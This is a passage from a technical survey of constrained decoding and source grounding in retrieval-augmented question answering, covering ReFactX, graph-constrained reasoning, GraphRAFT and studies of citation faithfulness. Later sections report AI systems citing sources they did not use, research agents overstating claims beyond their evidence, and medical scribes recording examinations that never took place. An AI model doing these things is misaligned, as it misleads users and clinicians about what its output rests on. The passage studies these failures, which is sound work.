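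A database query can count such facts directly. Hybrid-QA, an earlier system that lets a model search Wikipedia and query Wikidata, answered 95.9 percent of a Mintaka sample correctly with GPT-4. The comparison with ReFactX's 56.0 percent is rough, because ReFactX was tested with a different model and people graded Hybrid-QA's answers. But the gap is large enough to suggest that queries work better for a mixed set of questions.

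The comparison with Decoding on Graphs is closer. That system limits the model to a small graph around the people and things in the question. With Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 84.2 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while ReFactX scored 73.0 percent with the same model, even with more lenient grading. ReFactX scored higher, at 92.5 percent, only with a model ten times as large.

### The cost in time

Looking up the permitted tokens takes little time. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, writing 4,000 tokens took 300.1 seconds without the mask and 303.9 seconds with it, an increase of 1.3 percent.

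However, the model in this test was slow, at about 13 tokens per second. The mask added roughly one millisecond per token. If it added the same amount on hardware that generates 100 tokens per second, the increase would be about 9 percent. The measured overhead also leaves out the time a model spends writing a plan and several facts before its answer. ReFactX could still be faster than ordinary RAG because it doesn't have to wait for a search system or read long passages, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

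### When the most probable token leads to the wrong fact

Checking one token at a time distorts a model's choice of facts, as it does with quotations. In ReFactX, this can lead the model to a fact about an unrelated subject.

Suppose someone asks about a singer who performs under a stage name, but Wikidata lists her only under her birth name. Her stage name begins with token A and her birth name with token B. The mask still allows A because some other people's names in Wikidata begin with it.

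| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability that the model would then write a stored fact without a mask | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Total probability of the stored facts | 0.006 | 0.36 |
| Share of the total for both tokens | 2% | 98% |

Greedy decoding with a mask picks A because A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4. But the tree doesn't contain the stage name, so after picking A the model has to complete a fact about a different person. B would have led to the right person, and facts that begin with B account for 98 percent of the probability the model gives to stored facts.

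Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this effect in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral 8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends with a 1. Without a mask, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time. When they added a mask that permitted only "00000" and five-digit strings that start with 1, the success rate dropped to 30 percent. The model often began with a 0, which the mask allowed, and then had to write four more zeros.

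To avoid the problem, a program would have to choose each token v in proportion to

p(v | text so far) × c(text so far, v)

where c is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a permitted text. In the example, c is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B. A mask in effect sets c to 1 for every token it allows. Calculating c exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation.

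Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, estimates c by trial and error. It starts like an ordinary mask, with c = 1 for every permitted token. After each attempt, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates. Once its estimate of c for A is close to 0.01, it picks B about 98 percent of the time. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of attempts grows.

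But that number can be very large. They ran 2,000 attempts per task, mostly on small programming problems, and for some tasks this was far too few. On one problem, 1,588 of ASAp's attempts were correct, compared with 12 for an ordinary mask. On another, only 69 were correct, compared with 363 for the mask, which happened to favor the most probable program. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) concludes that ASAp is too inefficient for practical use.

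### How far beam search helps

ReFactX uses beam search with three beams, so it can keep both A and B as first tokens while it scores the tokens that follow. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, but A's only permitted continuation has a probability of 0.01 and B's has 0.9. After the second token, the beam that starts with A has a score of 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the beam that starts with B has 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the beam that starts with B ranks higher.

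This works only if the program doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities after masking. If it scales them up to add to 1, as a mask before the softmax does, A's only continuation gets a probability of 1, so A's beam keeps its score of 0.6 and beats B's 0.4. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions for GENRE and found that the one without scaling worked better. ReFactX's published formulas also leave out the scaling.

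Three beams may not be enough if the problem appears later. Suppose A has three permitted next tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and B has nine with 0.1 each. The three beams that start with A score 0.18 each, and those that start with B score 0.04 each. The program keeps the three that start with A and discards the rest, so it can't return to B if all of A's continuations lead to the wrong people.

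In *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied systems that find a document by writing its identifier. They ranked the 256 possible first tokens by the total relevance of the documents each leads to. Across three sets of search queries, the top token led to a relevant document for 70 to 91 percent of queries, but the top 50 tokens included only 54 to 68 percent of the tokens that led to relevant documents. Beam search is therefore probably better at finding one good fact than at finding all the relevant ones.

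Beam search may also affect the rest of the answer. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) describes an earlier system that alternates between free writing and text from a document collection, and warns that beam search can make the free writing worse.

### Newer corrections

Several newer methods try to correct the distortion at a lower cost than ASAp. They differ in how they spend the extra computation:

- *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) changes how far the program goes back after an error. A mask goes back one token and ASAp starts again from the beginning. This method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent token about which the model was uncertain.
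- *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) develops many partial texts in parallel and uses an estimate of where each is heading. It needs far fewer of them than the same procedure with an ordinary mask.
- *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes that the model first write a draft without a mask and then produce the final text under the mask, with the draft in its prompt. The draft makes the permitted tokens more probable.

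Özgü, Wu and colleagues introduced SHIM, probably the fastest of the corrections with published timings, in *The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026). They have a model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones obey a grammar. A small network learns from these to estimate c, and a program adds the logarithm of the estimate to the score of each permitted token. By a standard measure of divergence, the resulting probabilities were on average four to five times closer to the correct ones than with a mask alone. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as a mask, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

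SHIM may be hard to apply to Wikidata, however. Özgü and colleagues tested it on grammars for logical formulas and database queries, where the same few situations recur. A tree with 800 million facts has far more branches than 1,000 sample texts could cover. Having the model write a draft first would be easier to add, and ReFactX already does something similar when the model plans its answer. But a plan that uses the singer's stage name would make token A even more probable.

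### Real facts and wrong answers

The mask guarantees only that each completed fact is in the index, and the fact may still be irrelevant to the question. For example, a model asked about the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* could look up the film's composer, A. R. Rahman, and then his date of birth, and so give a wrong answer based on two real facts.

The mask also has no option for "not in the database", so once the model has written "Fact:", it has to complete some fact, even if Wikidata has nothing on the subject. The prompt includes an instruction to stop after, say, ten useless facts, but nothing enforces this.

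The mask is off after each fact, so the model could correctly write 1956-10-20 as a fact and then give 1965 as the answer. On Bank, every masked fact came from the bank's own graph, but half of Llama's answers were still wrong. A program could catch a wrong date by checking whether the final answer appears in one of the facts. This check would not help with counts or yes-or-no questions, whose answers don't appear in any single fact.

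The index also gets out of date. By December 2026, it was two years old, so it had no record of elections, marriages or deaths from those two years. Adding facts to a prefix tree is not difficult in principle. *To Know is to Construct* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one for an AI agent's memory and adds new entries during a conversation. To update ReFactX, an operator would have to change the stored counts along each new fact's path, remove facts that are no longer true, and repeat this for every vocabulary.

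One instruction in ReFactX's prompt makes an old index especially risky. If the user asks whether an event happened and the model finds no proof, it "can assume that event didn't happen". For example, if someone asks whether an actor who died in 2025 is dead and the index has no date of death, the model may answer "no" when it should say "I don't know". The same can happen with older events if Wikidata is incomplete or the model fails to find a fact that is there. The assumption is safer for a complete and current register of company owners, where a missing entry means there is no such owner.

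## Following only paths that exist in a knowledge graph with GCR

ReFactX lets a model look up single facts anywhere in Wikidata, and the model has to work out which ones to combine. Graph-constrained reasoning (GCR) makes a model follow a path, a chain of facts in which each fact starts from the person, place or thing that ended the one before. *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, by Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), describes a mask that allows only paths starting from something named in the question. They report better answers than earlier systems and "zero reasoning hallucination", meaning that every path exists in the graph. But a real path can still lead to a wrong answer, and if the graph lacks the necessary fact, the mask makes the model write some other path.

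### How GCR answers a question

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks who the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson is. GCR works in four steps:

1. A program finds the names in the question and matches them to entries in the graph, in this case the entry for Ferguson.
2. It collects all paths of one or two facts that start from this entry, turns each into a line of text, and stores the lines in a prefix tree.
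3. A small trained model writes ten of these paths, using beam search. One special token switches the mask on at the start of a path and another switches it off at the end. After each path, the model guesses the answer without a mask.
4. A larger general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, reads the ten paths and guesses and gives the final answer, also without a mask.

In the example, GCR's path leads from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and from Thomas to a parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, who is the correct answer.

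Since the tree covers only one question, it takes up about 0.5 MB, compared with 95 GB for ReFactX's index. Finding the names and building the tree takes about 0.28 seconds. The tree would grow quickly with longer paths. If every entry had 50 facts, there would be 2,500 paths of two facts and 125,000 of three. Allowing three or four facts also made the answers worse in the paper's tests, probably because it added more irrelevant paths than useful ones.

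To train the small model, Luo and colleagues took about 30,000 questions with known answers and found the shortest paths in the graph from each question's entry to its answer. This gave about 210,000 examples, but a shortest path isn't always the right reason for an answer. If a singer was born and died in Paris, both facts link the singer to Paris, so a question about the singer's birthplace also produces an example that uses the place of death.

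### Scores and speed

Luo and colleagues tested GCR on WebQSP and on CWQ, which has more complex questions. Both use Freebase, which has been out of service for years. In the table, "Hit" is the percentage of questions with at least one correct answer in the output. F1 also accounts for wrong and missing answers. RoG and GNN-RAG retrieve paths from the graph and put them in the prompt. In ToG, a model explores the graph step by step as an agent.

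| System | WebQSP: Hit | WebQSP: F1 | CWQ: Hit | CWQ: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| ToG with ChatGPT | 76.2 | not reported | 57.6 | not reported |
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GNN-RAG combined with RoG | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

On CWQ, the better version of GCR beats the combined system by 7 points in Hit but by only about 1 in F1. F1 is probably the better guide, because a system can raise its Hit score by listing more answers. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the published code for RoG and GNN-RAG accepts a correct name anywhere in the text, although their papers describe a stricter measure.

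GCR took 3.6 seconds per question on WebQSP and called a language model twice. The retrieval systems took between 0.9 and 2.6 seconds with one or two calls, and ToG took 16.1 seconds with an average of 11.6 calls. The number of calls slightly understates GCR's computation, because the small model generates ten paths in a single call. With one path instead of ten, GCR took 1.4 seconds, and with twenty it took 7.8.

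### How much the mask contributes

When Luo and colleagues removed the mask, the share of correct answers fell on WebQSP but stayed almost the same on CWQ. But only 48.1 percent of the correct CWQ answers came with a path that exists in the graph, compared with 100 percent with the mask. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) concludes that the two measures assess different properties.

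A model can give a correct answer after a false path. When asked where the football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the model without the mask wrote that he was born in Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The answer contradicts the path, so it presumably came from the model's training. With the mask, the path leads to Mobile, which helps a reader check the answer. But this doesn't prove that the model relied on the path, since it gave the same answer after a false one.

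Training matters at least as much as the mask. When an untrained Llama 3.1 8B chose the paths under the mask, ChatGPT's final answers reached a Hit score of only 28.3 on WebQSP, less than half of what ChatGPT scored with no graph at all. When a trained model with only 0.5 billion parameters chose the paths, the score rose to 87.5. Both models chose from paths in the graph, so the difference must come from how well they chose, and real but irrelevant paths can evidently produce worse answers than no paths at all.

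The small model can also work with graphs it has never seen, because a program only has to build a new tree. Luo and colleagues tested this on three more question sets, using 100 questions from each:

| Questions | ChatGPT | GCR with ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | GCR with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 85 | 92 | 89 | 94 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79 | 85 | 91 | 94 |
| MedQA | 64 | 66 | 75 | 79 |

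FreebaseQA uses the same graph as the training data, so only the other two sets test transfer to a new graph. The gains on those two sets are between two and six questions out of 100, which could partly be chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that the medical graph helped less than the common-sense one because using it requires specialist knowledge.

### Real facts and a false conclusion

Luo and colleagues illustrate a path with two facts: Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is the father of Charlie. They write that one could infer that Alice is Charlie's mother. But Bob may have had Charlie with someone else. Both facts would then be true and the mask would allow the path, but the conclusion would be false. This would still count as zero hallucination under the paper's definition, which covers only the path.

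The answer about Niall Ferguson's wife has the same weakness. The path shows that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child together, not that they are married. For someone who had a child with a former partner, the same kind of path could give the wrong name.

How often such an inference fails depends on the relations involved. Zhou and colleagues use a measure called confidence:

confidence = cases where the conditions and the conclusion are in the graph / cases where the conditions are in the graph

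Suppose a graph contains 1,000 cases in which a woman is married to a child's father, and it lists her as the child's mother in 850 of them. The rule "the father's wife is the mother" then has a confidence of 0.85. Some of the other 150 women are stepmothers, while others may be mothers whose link to the child is missing from the graph.

Zhou and colleagues built test questions using rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. Under one such rule, a child's father and uncle are brothers. This rule can fail because the uncle may be the mother's brother. A mask could ensure that every fact in such an argument comes from the graph, but the conclusion still might not follow from those facts.

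Luo and colleagues also asked a language model to rate how logically coherent GCR's paths are, and the average was 3.9 out of 5.

The mask's guarantee is still useful because it makes some mistakes easier to find. For a question about which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR returned "Queensland" instead of the district of South Brisbane. Its path went through a government position she held to the jurisdiction of that office. A reader can see from the path that the answer is about her office rather than her electorate.

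### Reasoning between the facts

GCR's small model writes a whole path before it can comment on any of it. *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the mask to one fact at a time. After each fact, the model writes freely about what it has found, then starts another fact or gives its answer. The method needs no training, but the prompt has to include the graph, which contains about 120 facts for a typical WebQSP or CWQ question.

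Each new fact must involve something that appears in the question or in an earlier fact. In one example, the model starts from the film *Blue Hawaii*. The mask allows it to continue with the film's actors or locations, and it chooses the location Hawaii. The program then adds all facts about Hawaii to the permitted set. The facts don't have to form a single chain, so a model can look up the directors of two films and then compare their dates of birth.

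Li and colleagues compared this with using the same prompt without the mask. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with known reasoning steps, between 11 and 20 percent of the facts the model wrote without the mask were missing from the graph or unconnected to the earlier steps. The mask reduced this to zero. But across three models and three sets of questions, it raised the share of correct answers by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points.

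The model can still choose facts from the graph that don't help answer the question. With the mask, the facts that the models wrote matched the correct reasoning steps with an F1 score of 69 to 80 percent. A language model extracted the facts in the 2WikiMultiHopQA graphs from text, so the mask may enforce some of that model's mistakes.

A model plans better when it is given the whole graph. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B only the facts it could choose next, its score on WebQSP fell from 92.6 to 86.3. GCR's small model is given only the question and the names in it, so it has to choose the first relation without information about where it leads. But GCR needs a much shorter prompt.

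A model can use the free text between facts to infer that Alice might be Charlie's stepmother. But no mask applies to that text, so the model could also generate the claim that she is his mother.

### Masking the query with GraphRAFT

A model can write a database query that returns the facts instead of writing the facts itself. *GraphRAFT* (Clemedtson and Shi, 2025) does this with Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. A program finds the names in the question, matches them to database entries, and lists the possible queries around those entries. The mask then lets the model write only queries on this list. The database runs the most probable ones, and a second trained model picks the answer from the results.

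In one example, the list contains 33 queries, and the question is which gene or protein is involved in a certain metabolic process and associated with "X-linked ichthyosis", a skin disease. Without a mask, the model would have ended the disease's name after "ichthyosis", and the query would have found nothing because the database calls the disease "X-linked ichthyosis syndrome". The mask makes the model write the full name.

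A query can also return all matching entries at once, but GCR generates only ten paths, which is a problem for questions with many answers. On WebQSP, its F1 was 83.5 for questions with five to nine answers but 63.2 for questions with ten or more.

Clemedtson and Shi tested GraphRAFT on STaRK-prime, a set of questions about a biomedical graph with 129,000 entries. The top answer was correct for 63.7 percent of questions, compared with 40.9 percent for the best earlier system. In a separate test on a smaller sample, they used the query results without the second model to see how much the mask helps:

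| Training data used | Top result correct with mask (%) | Top result correct without mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| One tenth | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| None | 14.7 | 0.0 |

The mask helped most when the model had little training, and it made almost no difference to the top result when the model was trained on all the data. This fits GCR's results, where training also had a large effect.

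Clemedtson and Shi call the queries "provably" correct, meaning only that the queries run and use names and relations that exist in the database. A query can meet both conditions and still retrieve the wrong thing, such as the genes associated with a disease when the question is about the drugs that treat it.

### When the right path is missing

When asked who plays Ken Barlow in the British soap opera *Coronation Street*, GCR answered "Ken Barlow". The correct answer is William Roache, but the graph didn't contain this fact. GCR's mask, like ReFactX's, has no option for a missing fact, so the small model had to write some other path.

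A developer could use the feasible mass, the share of probability on the permitted tokens, as a warning sign. If the graph's relations for Barlow, such as "spouse" and "occupation", together get only 3 percent of the probability, the right one may be missing from the graph. But this wouldn't catch cases where the model gives a high probability to an irrelevant relation that the graph contains.

GCR's tree contains paths of at most two facts, so it can't contain a full path to an answer three facts away, even if every fact on that path is in the graph. GCR's F1 was 43.8 on CWQ questions that require at least three steps, compared with 62.4 on two-step questions.

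Li and colleagues removed test questions whose answers were not in the graph, because they had found that models answer such questions from memory. This left 2,617 questions from CWQ. Luo and colleagues' test set has 3,531, so if both teams started from the same questions, about a quarter had no answer in the smaller graphs. The results for Decoding on Graphs therefore don't show how it handles missing facts.

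Other researchers have deliberately deleted facts from graphs, though none of these tests included GCR. In *Generate-on-Graph* (2024), ToG did worse with a graph missing 40 percent of the key facts than with no graph at all. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) reports that deleting facts lowered ToG's score on CWQ by 18.2 points. The paper's own method, which depends less on following individual facts, lost 10.8 points.

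Randomly deleting facts can make a question impossible to answer, so Zhou and colleagues deleted only facts that a system could still infer from others. All six systems they tested, including RoG and ToG, became less likely to find answers whose direct evidence had been deleted. The drop was smaller for systems trained for the task than for untrained ones.

In one case, the question was which organization is the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The graph still showed that the city contains Manhattan and that Manhattan's figure comes from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. But the system retrieved a path from the city through a phone number to Pace University and answered "Pace University". A mask like GCR's would not have blocked this path, because every step is in the graph.

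In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared how different kinds of missing facts affected results on about 1,000 questions. Deleting facts close to the answer hurt the results most. Deleting facts that involve the question's subject but not the answer often made no difference and sometimes improved the results, perhaps because it left fewer irrelevant facts to choose from.

The wrong starting point can cause the same failure even in a complete graph. Suppose someone asks where the computer scientist Michael Jordan teaches, and the program picks the entry for the basketball player. The tree then contains only paths that start from the player, and one of them might end at the university he attended. GraphRAFT has a similar weakness, because it picks the closest entry when it can't find an exact match for a name.

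The question sets behind GCR's main scores seem to come with the correct entries already marked, so those scores probably don't reflect mistakes in picking entries. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) tests other systems on altered questions. When an untrained Llama 3.1 8B chose among the answers a graph-based network proposed for CWQ questions, it did worse than the network's first choice. A general-purpose model at the end of the process may therefore not correct earlier mistakes.

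### Treating missing facts as unknown

Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, prove that no hard rule can fully solve the problem of missing facts by using only the graph. For example, two worlds could have identical graphs that don't say who plays Ken Barlow, with William Roache playing him in the first world and someone else in the second. A rule that uses only the graph must treat the claim "Roache plays Barlow" the same way in both. Rejecting the claim loses a true answer in the first world, while accepting it allows a false one in the second. A better search of the graph can't help, because the graph doesn't contain the missing fact.

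Li and Song also consider a soft constraint on whole paths:

new probability ∝ model's probability × exp(−λE)

E measures how poorly the graph supports a path, and λ sets how strongly poor support counts against that path. Suppose the model gives 90 percent to an unsupported path that leads to Roache, with E = 1, and 10 percent to a supported but irrelevant path, with E = 0. With λ = 2, the path to Roache has a probability of 55 percent. With λ = 4, it drops to 14 percent, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches zero, the same result as a hard constraint. A low λ preserves true answers that are missing from the graph, but it also lets the model write invented facts.

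The alternative is to let the system decline to answer, search again or check another source. The system must then distinguish claims that the graph contradicts from claims that are missing from it. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) uses three values to make this distinction, so a missing fact doesn't automatically rule out a possible answer.

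A database query can give a simple signal of this kind by returning nothing. GraphRAFT makes little use of this signal because it tries less probable queries until it has enough results for the second model. GCR could get a similar signal if a developer added a line such as "no suitable path" to every tree. The small model would also need training examples in which the right path is missing, because all its current examples end at the correct answer.

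## What a matching source does not show

An answer can copy its source exactly, cite it, make no unsupported claims, and still mislead. The source may be wrong, or another source may contradict it. The model may have answered from memory and found the citation afterwards. The answer may leave out an exception that changes its meaning. The automatic judge may have wrongly scored the answer as supported. Experiments from 2024 to 2026 found all four problems, though some of the published rates are less certain than they look.

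### When the source is false

Suppose someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the search returns a page claiming that it does. A model that keeps to its source will repeat this misconception. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often false passages mislead Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025.

A language model falsified the passage that came with each of 2,250 questions and claims from three public collections. In some passages it swapped a name or changed a date, and in others it contradicted a fact or added distracting evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

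| Method | All falsified passages | Swapped names | Distracting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 44.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0 | 58.4 | 68.8 |
| Prompted reflection | 67.0 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Instruction to override passages that conflict with established facts | 73.5 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| Context-driven decomposition | 78.1 | 88.0 | 69.9 |

Ordinary RAG scored 84.9 percent with the original passages, so falsifying them lowered its score by about 22 points. Even then, it did better than the model with no passage, probably because many falsified passages kept other useful evidence.

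"Prompted reflection" means giving an ordinary model instructions inspired by Self-RAG's reflection tokens. This model is not the trained Self-RAG model, so the 67.0 percent doesn't show how Self-RAG would perform.

In context-driven decomposition, the model writes the answer the passage implies and the answer it would give from memory. If they differ, it looks for the statement that causes the conflict and judges whether it is plausible. This method worked best on falsified passages but scored only 67.2 percent on the original ones. Based on these results, it would give more correct answers overall than ordinary RAG only if more than about 54 percent of passages were false, so it makes little sense for a company's own manuals.

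Chen and colleagues also ran a harsher test with 500 questions about common misconceptions. They gave the model only one passage, the misconception itself, and ordinary RAG answered 15.0 percent of the questions correctly. This is close to a worst case, since a real search usually returns several documents. They did not test the model without the passage, so some of the wrong answers may have come from the model's own memory.

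Agents that search the web many times and write long reports have the same weakness. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes 5,933 cases of credible-looking but false material. According to the paper, agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports, even though language models had consistently classified the material as misleading when asked to check it. Extra checks before and after the research made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

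### When sources disagree

Suppose one manual gives a limit of 40 bar and a newer one gives 25 bar. A model that answers "40 bar" and cites the older manual gets perfect scores for citation precision and recall, because both are calculated only from the answer and the sources it cites.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that checks whether documents disagree about the claims in an answer. A language model splits the answer into single claims and compares each one with every document separately. A claim counts as contested if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

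In one study, three models wrote a three-paragraph report on each of 100 topics, using web passages that disagreed. Between 51 and 54 percent of the claims were contested. Instructions to hedge and to point out conflicts barely helped, leaving the share between 50 and 56 percent.

These figures probably overstate the problem. If a report states that one manual gives 40 bar and another gives 25, the program may split this into two claims and count both as contested, although the sentence is what a technician needs. The contradicting documents also made up, on average, only 14 to 19 percent of the documents that either supported or contradicted a claim.

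The measure also gives every document the same weight, so an unreliable website can make a well-established fact look contested. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After a warning that its sources conflicted, the model switched to the wrong answer because several documents claimed that chewing the gum is also illegal.

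### Whether the model used what it cited

A correct citation isn't necessarily faithful, because the model may have written the statement from memory and looked for a match afterwards. To look for such citations, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, added it to a different passage, and checked whether the model then cited that passage for it, a test that Khan and Bhuyan later repeated. The model did so in 12 percent of cases when the altered passage was random, 57 percent (the figure often quoted) when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

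The 55 percent figure is especially hard to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan repeated this part of the test with a smaller model and first counted every citation to the altered passage anywhere in the answer. The model cited it in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the questions. But it had cited all these passages before anyone altered them, so the high rates don't measure the effect of the added words. When they counted only citations for the sentence in question, the rate fell to between 11 and 20 percent.

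They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on questions about web text (5.9 percent against 2.9). The experiment could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points. The result makes sense because the training didn't reward faithful citations.

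The citations may also have moved for a legitimate reason. Once a program has added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary, a model instructed to answer from the passages could reasonably cite that summary for those words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

Wallat and colleagues describe a more direct test but did not run it. The test is to change the relevant fact in the cited document. A model that relied on that document should then change its answer or use other evidence. For example, a developer could change the manual's limit from 40 to 35 bar and repeat the question. If the model still answers "40 bar" and cites the manual, it is presumably answering from memory.

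However, a model that passes this test will also repeat a manual's errors. The wrong answers that Chen and colleagues recorded on falsified passages result partly from reliance on the source. To follow a genuine update but reject a mistake, a model would need other evidence, such as the edition's date or a second source.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) points out that a model can accurately cite a real and relevant legal authority that had no effect on its verdict. A lawyer could then refute the model's stated argument by showing that the cited case doesn't apply, but the model might reach the same verdict without it.

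Asking the model to explain itself doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues inserted a line into the model's written reasoning saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage. Gemini's accuracy with context-driven decomposition dropped from 78.1 to 28.0 percent, so its answers depended heavily on the written reasoning. The same line made little difference with three Claude models, although decomposition had improved their accuracy too.

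### When an exception is missing

Suppose the manual contains the sentence "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar" and, two pages later, "In hot-water systems, the limit is 25 bar." A technician working on a hot-water system asks for the limit. The model answers "40 bar" and quotes the first sentence. The quotation is exact and supports the answer, but the technician may then open the valve at 35 bar, which is above the limit for hot-water systems.

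Models often drop such limits when they summarize research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, drew broader conclusions than the original in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when instructed to be accurate. In a direct comparison, the odds of overgeneralizing were 4.85 times as high for summaries by models as for summaries by people. If people overgeneralized in 10 percent of summaries, the models would do so in 35 percent.

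In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett looked for the same problem in long reports with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the claim. In one example, a report claimed that a method for training models across institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while strictly preserving privacy. The evidence showed that the method reduces the problem and that privacy attacks remain possible.

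To find such claims, one language model searches all the documents a report cites for evidence in favor of a claim, and another searches them for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge then compares the claim with both sets and gives a score from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the claim is materially misleading. The table shows the results on 65 research questions about AI:

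| System | Materially smoothed claims (%) | Severely smoothed claims, score 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52 | 4 |
| QUEST | 55 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60 | 6 |
| DR Tulu | 61 | 7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93 | 35 |

On three other sets of questions, at least 22 percent of each system's claims were materially smoothed. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact percentages. On a sample of 73 claims, a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more, though most disagreements were by one point.

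One cause seems to be that the systems rarely open the documents they cite. Luna opened 19 percent of its cited documents and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from the search results, which often leave out a study's limitations.

Singha Roy and colleagues then gave the two models the full text of the documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. For the hot-water example, this suggests giving the model the whole chapter and telling it to look for exceptions.

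### An audit of medical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's notes. They don't usually cite passages as a research agent does, but they do have a source, the transcript of the consultation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, summarize their audit of three scribes already in use. They ran 142 consultations through each scribe and checked the resulting 565 notes.

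At least one verified failure appeared in 31.3 percent of the notes. Excluding invented identity details and dates, which a patient record would normally supply, the figure was 24.8 percent. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. They presented what the patient reported as the doctor's observations.

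In three earlier human audits, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. A method that checks only what an answer contains can miss these errors. If a note leaves out a penicillin allergy, the transcript may still fully support every remaining sentence.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

Fox and colleagues tested whether language-model judges can find such omissions. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error, and had eight versions of a judge score them. The judges gave the faulty note a lower score in 79 to 94 percent of cases when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omitted fact. Guessing would give 50 percent.

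Different wording and repeated votes made little difference. Results improved more when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods found only 37 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 percent of correct notes.

Judges also have trouble with mixed evidence. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims for which a public dataset lists both supporting and contradicting evidence. The prompt explained in detail, with three examples, that the models could answer "conflicting", but they still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21 to 48 percent of the claims. In an earlier run, a panel of three judges rejected, with an average confidence of 0.96, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence contradicted the claim for healthy people but qualified this for people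 with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. Xu relied on the dataset's labels without having people confirm them.

Judges often disagree even about whether a passage supports a sentence. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o and human judges gave the same verdict 56 percent of the time when the people worked from scratch. Agreement rose to 72 percent when people edited existing verdicts, perhaps partly because they were reluctant to change them. Most disagreements involved partial support. A second person who reviewed the disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the first person, so the model was not wrong in every disagreement.

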